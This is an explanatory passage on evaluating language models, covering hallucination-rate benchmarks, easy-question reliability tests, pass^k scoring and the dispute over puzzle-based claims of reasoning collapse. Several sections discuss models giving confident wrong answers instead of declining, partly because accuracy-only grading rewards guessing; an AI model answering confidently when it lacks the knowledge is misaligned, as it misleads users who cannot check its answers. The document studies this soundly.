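Artificial Analysis designed a benchmark to measure this habit of guessing. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models answer from memory, without searching. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining to answer neither raises nor lowers it. Version 1.1, from October 2026, has 3,000 questions and leaves out those that had become too easy.

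The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is

wrong ÷ (wrong + partly right + declined).

It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists rates of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon in late October 2026. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* gave 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 that month, and its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* gave 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The firm ran the Gemini models at high effort and the other two at maximum effort.

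The differences in accuracy are much smaller. If a is a model's accuracy and h its hallucination rate, its net score as a fraction is a − h(1 − a). Claude Opus 5.5 had a net score of 48 and Gemini 4 Carbon had 54, which gives these approximate results:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% |

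Opus 5.5 is ahead by 6 points on accuracy, but a user who can't check the answers might well prefer Carbon, which gave less than a third as many wrong answers. Gemini 4 Argon's net score was outside the top three, the lowest of which was 46. With a rate of 4%, it therefore can't have answered more than about 49% of the questions correctly. OpenAI's nearest comparison is GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6 Astra's rate and its place on the September leaderboard imply that it answered at most about 63% of the older questions correctly.

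A low rate does not by itself make a model useful, because a model that declined every question would score 0%. Artificial Analysis reported that a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate in September, at 1%. *KGHaluBench* (2026), which presents another test of factual knowledge, reports that GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of the questions and considers this too many.

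Some wrong answers are not guesses. A model may assign a high probability to something false, perhaps because its training text repeated a common mistake. The error rate includes both these mistakes and wrong guesses, and only a measure of the model's confidence could separate them.

### What the spread says about later training

All four models come from companies that first train their language models to predict the next token, yet the models' rates range from 4% to 59%. Pretraining alone therefore explains little about how often a finished model guesses. The four models also differ in size and training text, so comparing models from the same company is more informative.

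In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the hallucination rate at maximum effort fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. Google had made a similar change earlier in the year. Gemini 3.1 Pro's hallucination rate was 38 points lower than Gemini 3 Pro's, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, while Artificial Analysis put accuracy at 55% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 56% for Gemini 3 Pro. The drop apparently came from declining far more often when the model lacked the answer, not from greater knowledge.

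Later training is the most likely reason, but neither comparison isolates it, because a company can also change the pretraining and the instructions between versions. Instructions alone can have a large effect. GPT-5-mini declined 63% of the SimpleQA questions, but only 1.5% when the prompt told it to guess.

Leaderboards have also begun to change. The main index of Artificial Analysis now gives a weight of 10% to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to avoiding hallucinations. Suppose that out of 100 questions a model gets 60 right and 20 wrong, and declines 20. It scores 10 × 0.60 for accuracy and 5 × 0.50 for declining half of the 40 questions it didn't get right, a total of 8.5 points. If it guessed on the 20 it declined, with a 25% chance of being right each time, it would on average get 65 right and 35 wrong. Its accuracy would rise from 60% to 65%, but its score would fall to 6.5.

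### Objections to the theory

The proofs depend on an idealised notion of truth. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), by Kalai and Vempala, gave an earlier version of the floor. As *Innovation* (2026) explains, it defines a fact as a statement that belongs to the source of the training documents. A model trained on Wikipedia would therefore be hallucinating whenever it produced a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 version avoids this by letting the errors be any set of statements, but it still sorts every plausible statement into valid or false, while real answers are often vague or partly right.

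Invented references are harder for the theory to explain. Most publications appear many times, on authors' web pages and in other papers' reference lists, so few should be facts seen only once. Yet models have been notorious for making references up. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that neural networks are a poor way to store titles. These errors don't contradict the theory, because it only sets a minimum error rate. But that means counting rare facts can't predict how often models will hallucinate, and a high error rate on common facts would never count against the theory.

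Kalai and colleagues offer less support for their claim that benchmarks keep models hallucinating. They did not train the same model under different grading rules and compare the results. Developers also faced much the same benchmarks in 2026, yet their models hallucinated at very different rates. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the 2025 work, Vempala argues that treating "I don't know" as an error during later training destroys calibration. GPT-4's calibration did get worse during reinforcement learning from human feedback, but labellers who like confident answers could have caused that without any benchmark.

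Kalai and colleagues tested whether stating the penalty changes how trained models answer. They gave SimpleQA to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. With a penalty of 1 point per error, GPT-5 averaged 0.05 points per question when the prompt didn't mention scoring and 0.18 when it did. All four models scored higher when the prompt explained the scoring, so part of the guessing depends on whether the prompt states the rules.

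At stated penalties of 3 and 9, however, all four models scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question. A test-taker who guessed only because the rules rewarded it would have stopped guessing. These models must also have overestimated their chances of being right, or failed to act on good estimates, and changing the grading would not by itself correct either fault.

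The experiment better supports a narrower claim, that accuracy scores discourage developers from fixing the problem. Kalai and colleagues had each model answer twice and decline if the two answers disagreed. This raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.28 under grading that deducted 1 point for each wrong answer without telling the model, but it lowered accuracy from 49% to 42%. The other three models showed the same pattern. A company that chose between the two versions by accuracy would have kept the one that made more mistakes.

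Kalai and colleagues concede that stating the penalty in the question also makes the test less like ordinary use. Someone who asks a chatbot about a drug dose rarely says how certain the answer must be, so the model has to estimate from the question how much a mistake would matter.

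## Humanity's First Exam: easy questions asked again and again

Examiners seldom repeat a question, because a pupil who works out 7 × 8 correctly today will almost certainly do so tomorrow. A language model picks its tokens partly by chance, so it can answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that measures how often this happens on questions most people can answer. Google DeepMind released the benchmark on 24 November 2026.

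The exam has 544 prompts in 20 categories, and 316 of them include an image (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). One image shows some coffee mugs, and the prompt asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. The answer is 4. Another shows a neon sign, and the prompt asks for the colour of the third letter of each word.

The prompts form 136 families of four. Each family has a seed question and three variations, which change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). GSM-Symbolic did much the same with school mathematics problems.

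### Choosing questions because models fail them

Kelly and colleagues began with mistakes that people had posted on X and Reddit after new models came out. They collected 500 trial prompts from these posts, public lists of failures and elementary exams, and identified 23 narrow skills that the prompts tested. They then wrote new seed questions that each had to test a single skill, be easy to explain and need no expert knowledge. A wrong answer from a leading model also had to look absurd.

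A seed also had to produce at least one wrong answer when five models each answered it four times. The models, which the researchers used in May and June 2026, were Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. In all, 321 seeds met every condition, though the final exam has only 136 families.

One error in 20 attempts is a low threshold. The table shows how likely a question is to meet it if all five models are equally accurate and their errors are independent.

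| Accuracy of each model on the question | Chance of at least one error in 20 attempts |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 2% |
| 99% | 18% |
| 95% | 64% |
| 80% | 99% |

Even so, the rule changes what a score means. Suppose that, out of 1,000 easy questions, models answer 900 correctly 99.9% of the time and the other 100 only 80% of the time, so the overall error rate is about 2%. The rule would keep about 18 of the 900 and 99 of the 100. The same models would have an error rate of 17% on those questions.

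The exam therefore can't show how often models fail easy questions in general. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, wrongly concludes that the best model fails about one in thirteen easy questions. The figure applies to families of questions whose seeds an earlier model had already failed. Kelly and colleagues say they aim to measure a "reliability floor", and for that it makes sense to look where models are weakest.

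Humanity's Last Exam used a much stricter filter: Scale Labs required most questions to stump several leading models. The milder rule for Humanity's First Exam lets in some questions that a model got wrong only once by chance, and models will usually get those right on another try. The selection also didn't use the newest models. Both facts help explain why the top single-attempt scores are so high.

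The make-up of the panel could also affect the ranking. Google's models made 8 of the 20 attempts on each seed, Anthropic's made 8 and OpenAI's made 4. If new models share some weaknesses with older ones from the same company, the exam will contain more questions that are hard for Google's and Anthropic's models. As Rojas points out, two OpenAI models beat Google's best-placed model on Google's own exam. Those two models may well be more reliable, but the panel probably gave them a small advantage.

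To keep the exam difficult, Google has offered $50,000 in prizes for everyday questions that current models get wrong, and winning entries may shape later versions. If each version adds questions that the latest models fail, a flat score over several years won't mean that models have stopped improving.

### pass@k and pass^k

The usual score for a benchmark is pass@1, the share of single attempts that succeed. When a model tries each question k times, there are two further ways to score it. pass@k is the chance that at least one of the k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. If each attempt at a question succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

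pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

| p | pass@4 | pass^4 | pass^16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 6% | 0.002% |
| 90% | 99.99% | 66% | 19% |
| 98% | almost 100% | 92% | 72% |

pass@k suits tasks where someone can check the answers and keep a good one, such as a program that either runs or doesn't. For a task that runs unattended, pass^k is more relevant.

Faisal reports that DeepMind sampled each prompt six times, without web search or code. A standard way to get a four-attempt score from six samples is to average over every possible choice of four. If a model answers a prompt correctly five times out of six, all 15 possible choices include a right answer, so pass@4 is 100%. Only 5 of the 15 leave out the wrong answer, so pass^4 is 33%.

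The exam's main measure, family pass^4, applies the strict rule to a whole family. A model gets credit only if it answers all four prompts correctly on all four attempts, for a total of 16 correct answers. Faisal describes the lenient counterpart, family pass@4, as solving a family at least once.

### Results, and errors that cluster

Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models, including smaller and faster ones. The top five got 96% to 98% of single attempts right and scored 100% on family pass@4. On family pass^4 they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Outside the top five, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7% and the weakest model scored 18.6%. With only 136 families, a score like Astra's has a margin of error of four or five points.

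The fall from 98% to 86% is much smaller than independent errors would have caused. Astra got 97.8% of single attempts right. If each attempt had carried an independent 2.2% risk of error, it would have cleared 0.978^16, or about 70%, of the families. It actually cleared 92.4%. Independent errors would have left the top five with between 52% and 72%, and all of them did better.

The reason is that the errors cluster. Astra gave an average of 16 × 0.022 = 0.35 wrong answers per family, but only 7.6% of families contained any. Those families therefore averaged about 0.35 ÷ 0.076 = 4.6 wrong answers each. If the errors were independent, the average would be 1.2. So Astra is almost perfectly reliable on most families, but gets more than a quarter of its answers wrong on a few.

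A model that makes four or five errors in a family might have failed each of the four prompts about once, or it might have failed one prompt every time and never failed the other three. In the first case it has the skill but uses it unreliably, so asking several times and taking the most common answer would help. In the second case the most common answer to the failed prompt would still be wrong.

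Kelly and colleagues set out to learn whether models lack an ability or fail to use it consistently. Family pass@4 may be too lenient to show that inconsistency is the cause, although the perfect scores seem to favour that explanation. If one right answer among the 16 is enough to pass a family, a model that is right a quarter of the time would pass 99% of families. If the model needs at least one right answer to each of the four prompts, it would pass only 22%. The weakest of the 18 models scored about 99%, which is easier to explain if one right answer is enough. The pass@4 scores for individual prompts are better evidence, because they would reveal a prompt that a model always fails.

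Clustered errors are easier to manage for anyone who can test a model on their own task first. If a firm needs to read the same kind of form thousands of times, a model with clustered errors will probably either handle that form well or fail so often that a short trial reveals it. Independent errors at a rate of 2% would be harder to catch, and the firm couldn't avoid them by choosing the task carefully.

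*Humanity's First Exam* covers only short, single questions, but *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) separated the same two kinds of failure on longer tasks. Two models, the weaker Luna and the stronger Sol, looked for the causes of faults, with three runs on each case. The share of cases solved at least once was only 2 to 7 percentage points higher for Sol. The share solved in some runs but not all was 32–36% for Luna and 7–8% for Sol, so most of Sol's advantage was in consistency. With one of the methods, Luna's score ranged from 62% to 76% between runs, so a benchmark that runs each method only once could rank two methods in the wrong order.

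### How people did

Four people answered each seed question, and a seed entered the final exam only if at least three of them got it right. Faisal reports that they averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, an error rate of 9.2%. If that average covers the seeds in the final exam, about 37% of those seeds had one wrong answer, since each could have at most one wrong answer out of four.

The top five models scored 96% to 98% on single attempts, higher than the people did. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the models' scores also include the variations. The selection of questions should have favoured the people, because the researchers kept those that most people got right and some older model got wrong.

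The exam mainly measures whether a test-taker can answer all 16 prompts in a family correctly. If people's errors were independent, an accuracy of 90.8% would let them clear only 21% of families. Their errors probably cluster, which would raise that figure, and many may have been lapses of attention that a second look would correct. But the raters' results don't support the claim that people would routinely answer all 16 prompts correctly. It can still be reasonable to demand more of a model than of a person, for instance when the model makes thousands of decisions that nobody checks.

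### Questions collected from students

*Blind-Spots-Bench* (Santelmo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) is another benchmark of easy questions, written by students in a graduate AI course at EPFL, a Swiss university. The researchers asked each student for five questions that people would find easy but leading chatbots had failed. The students supplied about 287 in October 2025. Removing duplicates and questions that were too easy for models or too hard for people left 235. Of these, 108 use only text, 43 ask about an image and 84 ask the model to draw one.

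The researchers tested 38 models. Each model answered the questions that required written answers four times, normally without tools. The table shows each model's average accuracy and the share of questions it got right at least once.

| Model | Text, average | Text, at least once | Image questions, average | Image questions, at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 76.9% | 36.0% | 44.2% |
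| GPT-5 | 70.6% | 82.4% | 37.8% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.3% | 90.7% | 66.9% | 76.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.0% | 89.8% | 58.7% | 74.4% |

GPT-5 was a leading model when the students wrote their questions, so its 70.6% is surprisingly high for a set of questions that chatbots had failed. Some students may have used a weaker model or a setting with less reasoning. Selecting questions based on a few failures would also produce a high score, because a chatbot that gets a question wrong in one conversation may get it right in the next. Screenshots of absurd mistakes on social media are weak evidence for the same reason.

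The results show both kinds of failure. GPT-5.5 never solved about 10% of the text questions in four attempts. Inconsistency lowered its score by a further 5.8 points, from 89.8% of questions solved at least once to an average accuracy of 84.0%. Each question it solved only some of the time had one, two or three wrong answers out of four, so these must make up between 8% and 23% of the questions. GPT-5.5's pass^4 is therefore between 67% and 82%.

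Santelmo and colleagues did not give the questions to people, and some are harder than they look. One asks for three integers, none of them zero, for which

exp(9 log a) − exp(18 log(c)/2) + (b³)³ = 0.

This simplifies to a⁹ + b⁹ = c⁹, which has no solution according to Fermat's Last Theorem. Most people would not find the question easy, though someone who knows the theorem may find it amusing. The researchers also warn that the students mostly wrote questions to defeat two particular models, so the set may miss other models' weaknesses.

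Letting models run Python had mixed effects. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained 9 points on the text questions, while GPT-5.4 lost 5. Santelmo and colleagues found that models often wrote correct code but gave it the wrong input, for example by miscopying a string from the question. A tool therefore doesn't always remove a weakness with exact text. McCoy and colleagues' account predicts such errors when the string is unusual, but nobody has checked whether the miscopied strings were the unusual ones.

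### Mostly errors of vision

Visual perception accounts for 73% of the wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam. Misjudged positions, directions and paths make up 31% of all errors, and miscounted objects another 23%. Since 58% of the prompts include an image, visual errors would be common even if images were no harder than text. But even if all the other errors came from text prompts, models would still have failed image prompts about twice as often as text prompts.

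The selection rule may have increased the share of visual questions. If the panel models seldom failed verbal questions, few verbal seeds would qualify, and the exam has no families on analogies and only two on cause and effect. So the 73% doesn't estimate how many everyday errors come from vision. Results on blind-spots-bench confirm that vision is a weakness. No model correctly answered more than 57% of the benchmark's 21 questions on counting things in pictures, and even GPT-5.5 scored 25 points lower on image questions than on text questions.

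Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text and symbolic tasks. This is probably because reasoning can't recover details that the model missed in the image. In many models, a separate component converts the image into numbers before the language model uses it. If that component merges two overlapping mugs, the language model's count may be one short however long it reasons. With a text prompt, the model can refer back to the exact words while it reasons.

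On that explanation, next-token prediction has little to do with most of the errors, though it could contribute to some. In McCoy and colleagues' account of ciphers, a model gives a probable answer when it can't determine precisely which answer fits, and an unclear view of a picture would create the same uncertainty. Santelmo and colleagues cite research in which models report patterns that are common in their training data instead of what a picture shows. For example, a model might answer that a dog has four legs when the picture shows five. But a system trained only to label photographs would also learn that dogs have four legs, so the mistake would not show that next-token prediction was the cause.

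Two of the exam's text categories are closer to what McCoy and colleagues predicted. In one, models must manipulate symbols by a rule and ignore their meaning, and in the other, they must follow instructions to suppress their natural output. Together these categories have 21 of the 136 families, and both belong to the text and symbolic tasks, where extra reasoning helps most. The failures easiest to blame on next-token prediction are therefore a small part of the exam, and probably among the easier ones to reduce.

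## Puzzle tests that overstated what models cannot do

A benchmark made of questions that models have already failed, such as Google DeepMind's set of easy questions, can't show how often models fail in general, but the failures it records are real. Other tests designed to expose weaknesses have recorded failures that came partly from the tests themselves. In the best-known example, from June 2025, six Apple researchers, four of whom had also worked on GSM-Symbolic, reported that reasoning models' accuracy collapses on puzzles above a certain size.

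### Four puzzles and a collapse

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, turned to puzzles because they distrusted mathematics exams. Models had done worse on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 one, while people had done better, which suggests that models had seen some of the 2024 problems in training. With a puzzle, researchers can increase the size without changing the rules, and a program can check every move. They used four:

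- **Tower of Hanoi.** The solver moves a stack of n disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, and may never put a disk on a smaller one.
- **Checker Jumping.** Red and blue checkers in a row swap sides by sliding into the one empty space or jumping over a checker of the other colour.
- **River Crossing.** Several actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.
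- **Blocks World.** The solver rearranges stacks of lettered blocks and may move only the top block of a stack.

The researchers mainly tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, DeepSeek's R1 and V3, and o3-mini, with 25 attempts at each puzzle size. Claude and the DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens. The ordinary models did at least as well as the reasoning models on small puzzles. The reasoning models did better on medium ones, and beyond a certain size both kinds scored close to zero. DeepSeek-R1 still succeeded in 18.2% of its attempts at Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, but its success rate collapsed at nine.

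Near the point of collapse, the reasoning models also began to write shorter reasoning, although most were far from their token limit. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities and that current approaches might be running into fundamental barriers.

### Long solutions and small mistakes

To move n disks, the solver moves the n − 1 smaller disks out of the way, moves the largest disk, and then moves the smaller ones back on top of it. The shortest solution, M(n), therefore has twice as many moves as the one for n − 1 disks, plus one:

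M(n) = 2 × M(n − 1) + 1 = 2^n − 1.

Three disks take 7 moves, 10 take 1,023 and 15 take 32,767. The method is the same for every size, so someone who understands it for 5 disks understands it for 15. But the models had to write out every move, and a single illegal one made the whole solution wrong. The table shows how quickly that requirement grows. Its last two columns assume that mistakes are independent.

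| Disks | Moves | Tokens, at 10 per move | Chance of no mistake if each move is 99% reliable | Chance if each move is 99.9% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | almost 0 | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

The figure of 10 tokens per move comes from *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a widely shared reply. At that rate, 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 disks but not 13. Shojaee and colleagues had tested larger stacks, and removed everything above 12 disks from a revised version. But the limit does not explain the collapse at eight or nine disks, because those solutions are much shorter.

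Lawsen's first version had claimed that it did, putting the limit at six or seven disks on the assumption that models repeat the whole list of moves at every step. Readers pointed out that they don't. The corrected version argues instead that models choose to stop early, and quotes one that broke off "to avoid making this too long". Claude Opus did most of the writing, and Lawsen later called the reply a joke filled with errors, according to The Decoder.

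Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and reported very high accuracy from a small number of trials. Such programs are probably in the training data, as Shojaee and colleagues point out, so the result is weaker evidence of reasoning than it looks. It still suggests that the models had the method but made errors when carrying it out step by step.

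*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) provides better evidence for this. It always used 10 disks and varied only how many of the first moves a model had to give. It labelled the disks in random order so that a memorised solution would not help. Accuracy collapsed as the number of moves grew, and the curve fitted what an accumulation of small random errors would produce.

Shojaee and colleagues had considered a similar explanation. They set DeepSeek-R1 to always pick its most probable token, and its accuracy still collapsed, so random sampling was not the main cause. But a model can make occasional mistakes without random sampling, whenever its most probable token is wrong.

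An accumulating risk of error only roughly explains where the first mistakes came, and the error rate per move evidently isn't constant. The first mistakes typically came around move 40 or 50 with 8 disks and around move 100 with 10, as error rates of 1–2% per move would produce. But at 2%, Claude would have solved only about half of its five-disk puzzles, and it solved nearly all of them. It also sometimes failed before move 50 with 12 disks, even though it had got past move 100 with 10.

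The researchers' most striking result was that models did no better when the prompt contained the algorithm, even though following a procedure should be easier than finding one. For Tower of Hanoi, models probably knew the algorithm already. For Checker Jumping, the supplied "algorithm" was to try every possible move and backtrack from dead ends. A model following it still has to do the whole search, so this result is weak evidence about whether models can carry out known steps.

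### River crossings with no solution

The river-crossing results contained a plain mistake. If the boat holds k people, a crossing with n pairs is possible only when

k ≥ 4 or n ≤ 2k − 1.

A boat for three can take at most five pairs across. Shojaee and colleagues had tested models on six or more pairs with this boat and counted every answer as a failure. Their revised version keeps only the puzzles with fewer than six pairs. They maintain that their conclusion stands because most models already failed with three pairs, which takes 11 moves.

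Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated the test with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only crossings that have a solution. The model had little difficulty with two-person boats, which can get at most three pairs across, so the failure that Shojaee and colleagues still relied on did not occur in another reasoning model of the same year. The hardest cases were four and five pairs with a three-person boat.

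With a boat for four, Gemini reliably took 100 pairs across. This is easier than it sounds, because one pair can ferry the others over one pair at a time and row back for the next, which takes 197 crossings and never breaks a rule. Still, the result shows that a model can get a long answer right when the moves follow a simple pattern.

On Tower of Hanoi, by contrast, Gemini still failed consistently from about eight disks, even when Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked for only a few moves at a time and gave it the current position before each request. They conclude that the length of the output was not the whole problem and that the model has real difficulty with the puzzle. However, errors still accumulate when the task is split up, because all 255 moves for eight disks have to be right. Two copies of Gemini taking turns did worse, often making legal moves back and forth without getting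 closer to a solution.

### What was left, and newer models

After these corrections, the only remaining failure was that 2025 reasoning models without tools could not reliably write out solutions to Tower of Hanoi with more than about eight disks. None of these studies tested people on the puzzles, so nobody knows how many could list, without a mistake, the 255 moves that eight disks require.

The weakness persisted in the next models. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) reports such limits on nine kinds of puzzle, including Tower of Hanoi, in models such as Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5 Pro. Newer models have since overtaken both, and it is unclear at what puzzle size the best models of late 2026 would fail. *LEAD* (2026) treats the weakness as a problem of execution. It gives the model the best strategy and compares ways of carrying it out,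 such as asking for each move separately and showing only the current position.

The Apple paper's broader conclusion about reasoning has not held up well. Soon after the paper appeared, reasoning models won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026). The same article describes later research in which such models solved visual puzzles using superficial shortcuts, so a high score on a reasoning test can also be misleading.

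Some critics objected to testing models without tools. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, argue that flaws in the experiments rather than a limit on reasoning may explain the collapse, which they call an "agentic gap". Lawrence Chan, in *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, asks why anyone should judge the model alone when even ordinary chatbots can run code. Shojaee and colleagues reply that a student might want to use software in an integration exam, but the teacher already knows the answers and wants to see whether the student understands the method. This is a fair reply for a test of understanding, but a test that requires 1,023 moves in a row mostly measures how carefully the student copies.

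### Nested sentences: practice for people, none for models

An earlier dispute over grammar shows how much test conditions can matter. In "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red", one clause sits inside another. "Holds" has to agree with "man", and "are" with "keys", even though other nouns come between them.

Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021) tested four sizes of GPT-2 on such sentences in *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, checking whether the model gave the right form of the verb a higher probability than the wrong one. GPT-2 made few errors on the inner verb without the phrase "near the cabinet". With it, GPT-2 fell below chance in one condition, where the inner subject is singular and the nouns on both sides of it are plural, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds". Lakretz and colleagues saw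 this as a shortcoming in processing nested structure, which many linguists consider central to human language.

The figures for people came from an Italian experiment reported in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020). The researchers explained the task to 61 students and gave them 40 practice sentences at the start of each of two sessions. After every sentence, the students saw on the screen whether they had answered correctly. GPT-2 received no instructions, examples or feedback.

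In a study that first appeared in 2022, Andrew Lampinen put two or eight example sentences in the prompt for Chinchilla, DeepMind's language model, giving it something closer to what the students had received. According to Lappin's *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026), two examples were enough for even the 7-billion-parameter version to do at least as well as people. The 70-billion-parameter version beat people on almost all the nested sentences, and both versions improved with eight examples.

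Lampinen also reexamined the human data. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) reports that, even after training, people seem to have performed near chance the first few times they saw the hardest sentences. A researcher who looked only at those first attempts might have concluded that people can't process nested clauses either.

Chinchilla is a stronger model than GPT-2, so the examples may not account for the whole change. But size alone doesn't seem to explain it either, because the much larger GPT-3 also failed to beat chance in the hardest condition when given no examples. The models still didn't match people exactly, doing better in some cases and worse in others. The students saw each word for a quarter of a second and could not look back, while a language model can use every earlier word in the sentence.

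### How incidental demands can hide an ability

A child may understand a story and still fail a question about it because the wording is confusing or there is too much to remember. Psychologists who study children call such obstacles task demands. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, asked whether these demands hurt weak models more than strong ones, as they hurt younger children more than older ones. They tested 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, none trained further after pretraining.

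They compared two ways of testing the same ability in four areas:

| Ability | More demanding test | Less demanding test |
|---|---|---|
| Completing patterns of digits | Write the answer | Choose among given answers |
| Resisting a tempting wrong answer | Write the answer | Choose between the right answer and the tempting one |
| Predicting the last word of a passage | Answer a question about which word comes next | Measure the word's probability directly |
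| Telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones | Say which of two sentences is better | Compare the probabilities of the two sentences |

In three of the four areas, the gap between the two tests was significantly smaller for larger models. The exception was puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, like the one about the prices of a pencil and a pen that GPT-4 got wrong when it had to answer at once. Hu and Frank also tested one 7-billion-parameter model on digit patterns and word prediction at ten points during its training. On both tasks, the model showed the ability earlier in training when given the less demanding test.

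Part of the gap on digit patterns may be luck. A model with no ability will score close to zero when it has to write the answer but will sometimes guess right from a list, which helps the weakest models most. The grammar results don't have this problem because a guess has a 50% chance of being right under both methods. The gap shrank on grammar too, though the result was only just significant (p = 0.046).

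### Competence and performance

Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, an underlying ability, from performance, what someone does on a particular occasion. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define the two without assuming a human mind. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success, and competence is its capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or perform badly despite having it because they panic in the exam.

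Researchers who study models readily accept that a good score doesn't prove an ability, but Millière and Rathkopf think they too often forget that a bad score doesn't prove the lack of one. Another obstacle the two cite is a limit on how much computation a model may do before it answers. McCoy and colleagues imposed such a limit when they asked GPT-4 to decode ciphers immediately, though the limit applied equally to both versions of each task.

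For example, an experimental model had to fill in the blank in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and "had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big". With the same parameters, the model scored "jars" higher after a few internal steps and "glow sticks" higher after more steps.

*Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) objects that the distinction between competence and performance doesn't carry over to language models. People find deeply nested sentences hard because they run out of time and memory, but nothing suggests that more of either would change how a model handles them. Lampinen's results don't address this objection directly, because he added examples, not time. Reasoning models often solve harder problems when they can write more before answering, so the distinction seems to apply to at least some tasks.

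A more practical difficulty is that anyone can explain away a failure by blaming the test. Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute over letter patterns, in which models did well with the normal alphabet and worse with a scrambled one. One side concluded that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. The other replied that the scrambled version requires counting, which models do badly. Such an explanation is credible only if the model succeeds once someone removes the supposed obstacle. The obstacle was real for river crossings, where models were given puzzles with no solution, and probably for nested sentences. But Gemini still failed at Tower of Hanoi when asked for fewer moves at a time.

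The ability a test is supposed to measure also matters. Writing out 1,023 moves is incidental if the question is whether a model can find the method, but it is the task itself for someone who needs the moves. If a warehouse asks a model for a list of 1,000 steps, one slip makes the list faulty, even if the model could explain the method perfectly. Similarly, an ability that appears only after eight worked examples doesn't help ordinary users, who supply none.

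A company can often close the gap by letting the model run a program, checking each step, or putting the examples in the prompt. It then has to test the whole setup, since the model may not call the program or may give it the wrong input. A low score on a demanding test offers little assurance that a model can't do something dangerous, because another user may find an easier way to ask.

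## Do exam scores predict performance on other tasks?

A test's predictive validity is how well its scores predict success at something else. If exam scores reflected no real ability in models, as the harshest objection to exams claims, a model that scored high on one benchmark would do no better than other models on very different ones.

Models that rank high on one benchmark tend to rank high on others. In *Benchmark correlations*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models. The median rank correlation was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

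### Summarising many benchmarks with one number

Imagine a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most between models. This sum is the first component, and its share of the total variance shows how much of the table one number can replace. If n benchmarks have the same spread of scores and every pair has a correlation of r, then

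share of the first component = (1 + (n − 1) × r) ÷ n.

The first principal component explains 10% of the variance in standardized scores on ten uncorrelated benchmarks, and 73% if every pair of benchmarks correlates at 0.7. A dominant component therefore means that scores on different benchmarks rise and fall together.

Factor analysis models each benchmark score as a combination of one or more hidden factors plus noise, much as psychologists model a questionnaire answer as a trait plus noise. The noise term covers whatever is peculiar to one benchmark, such as an awkward answer format. Principal component analysis has no such term, so a quirk of one benchmark can appear in its results as part of an ability.

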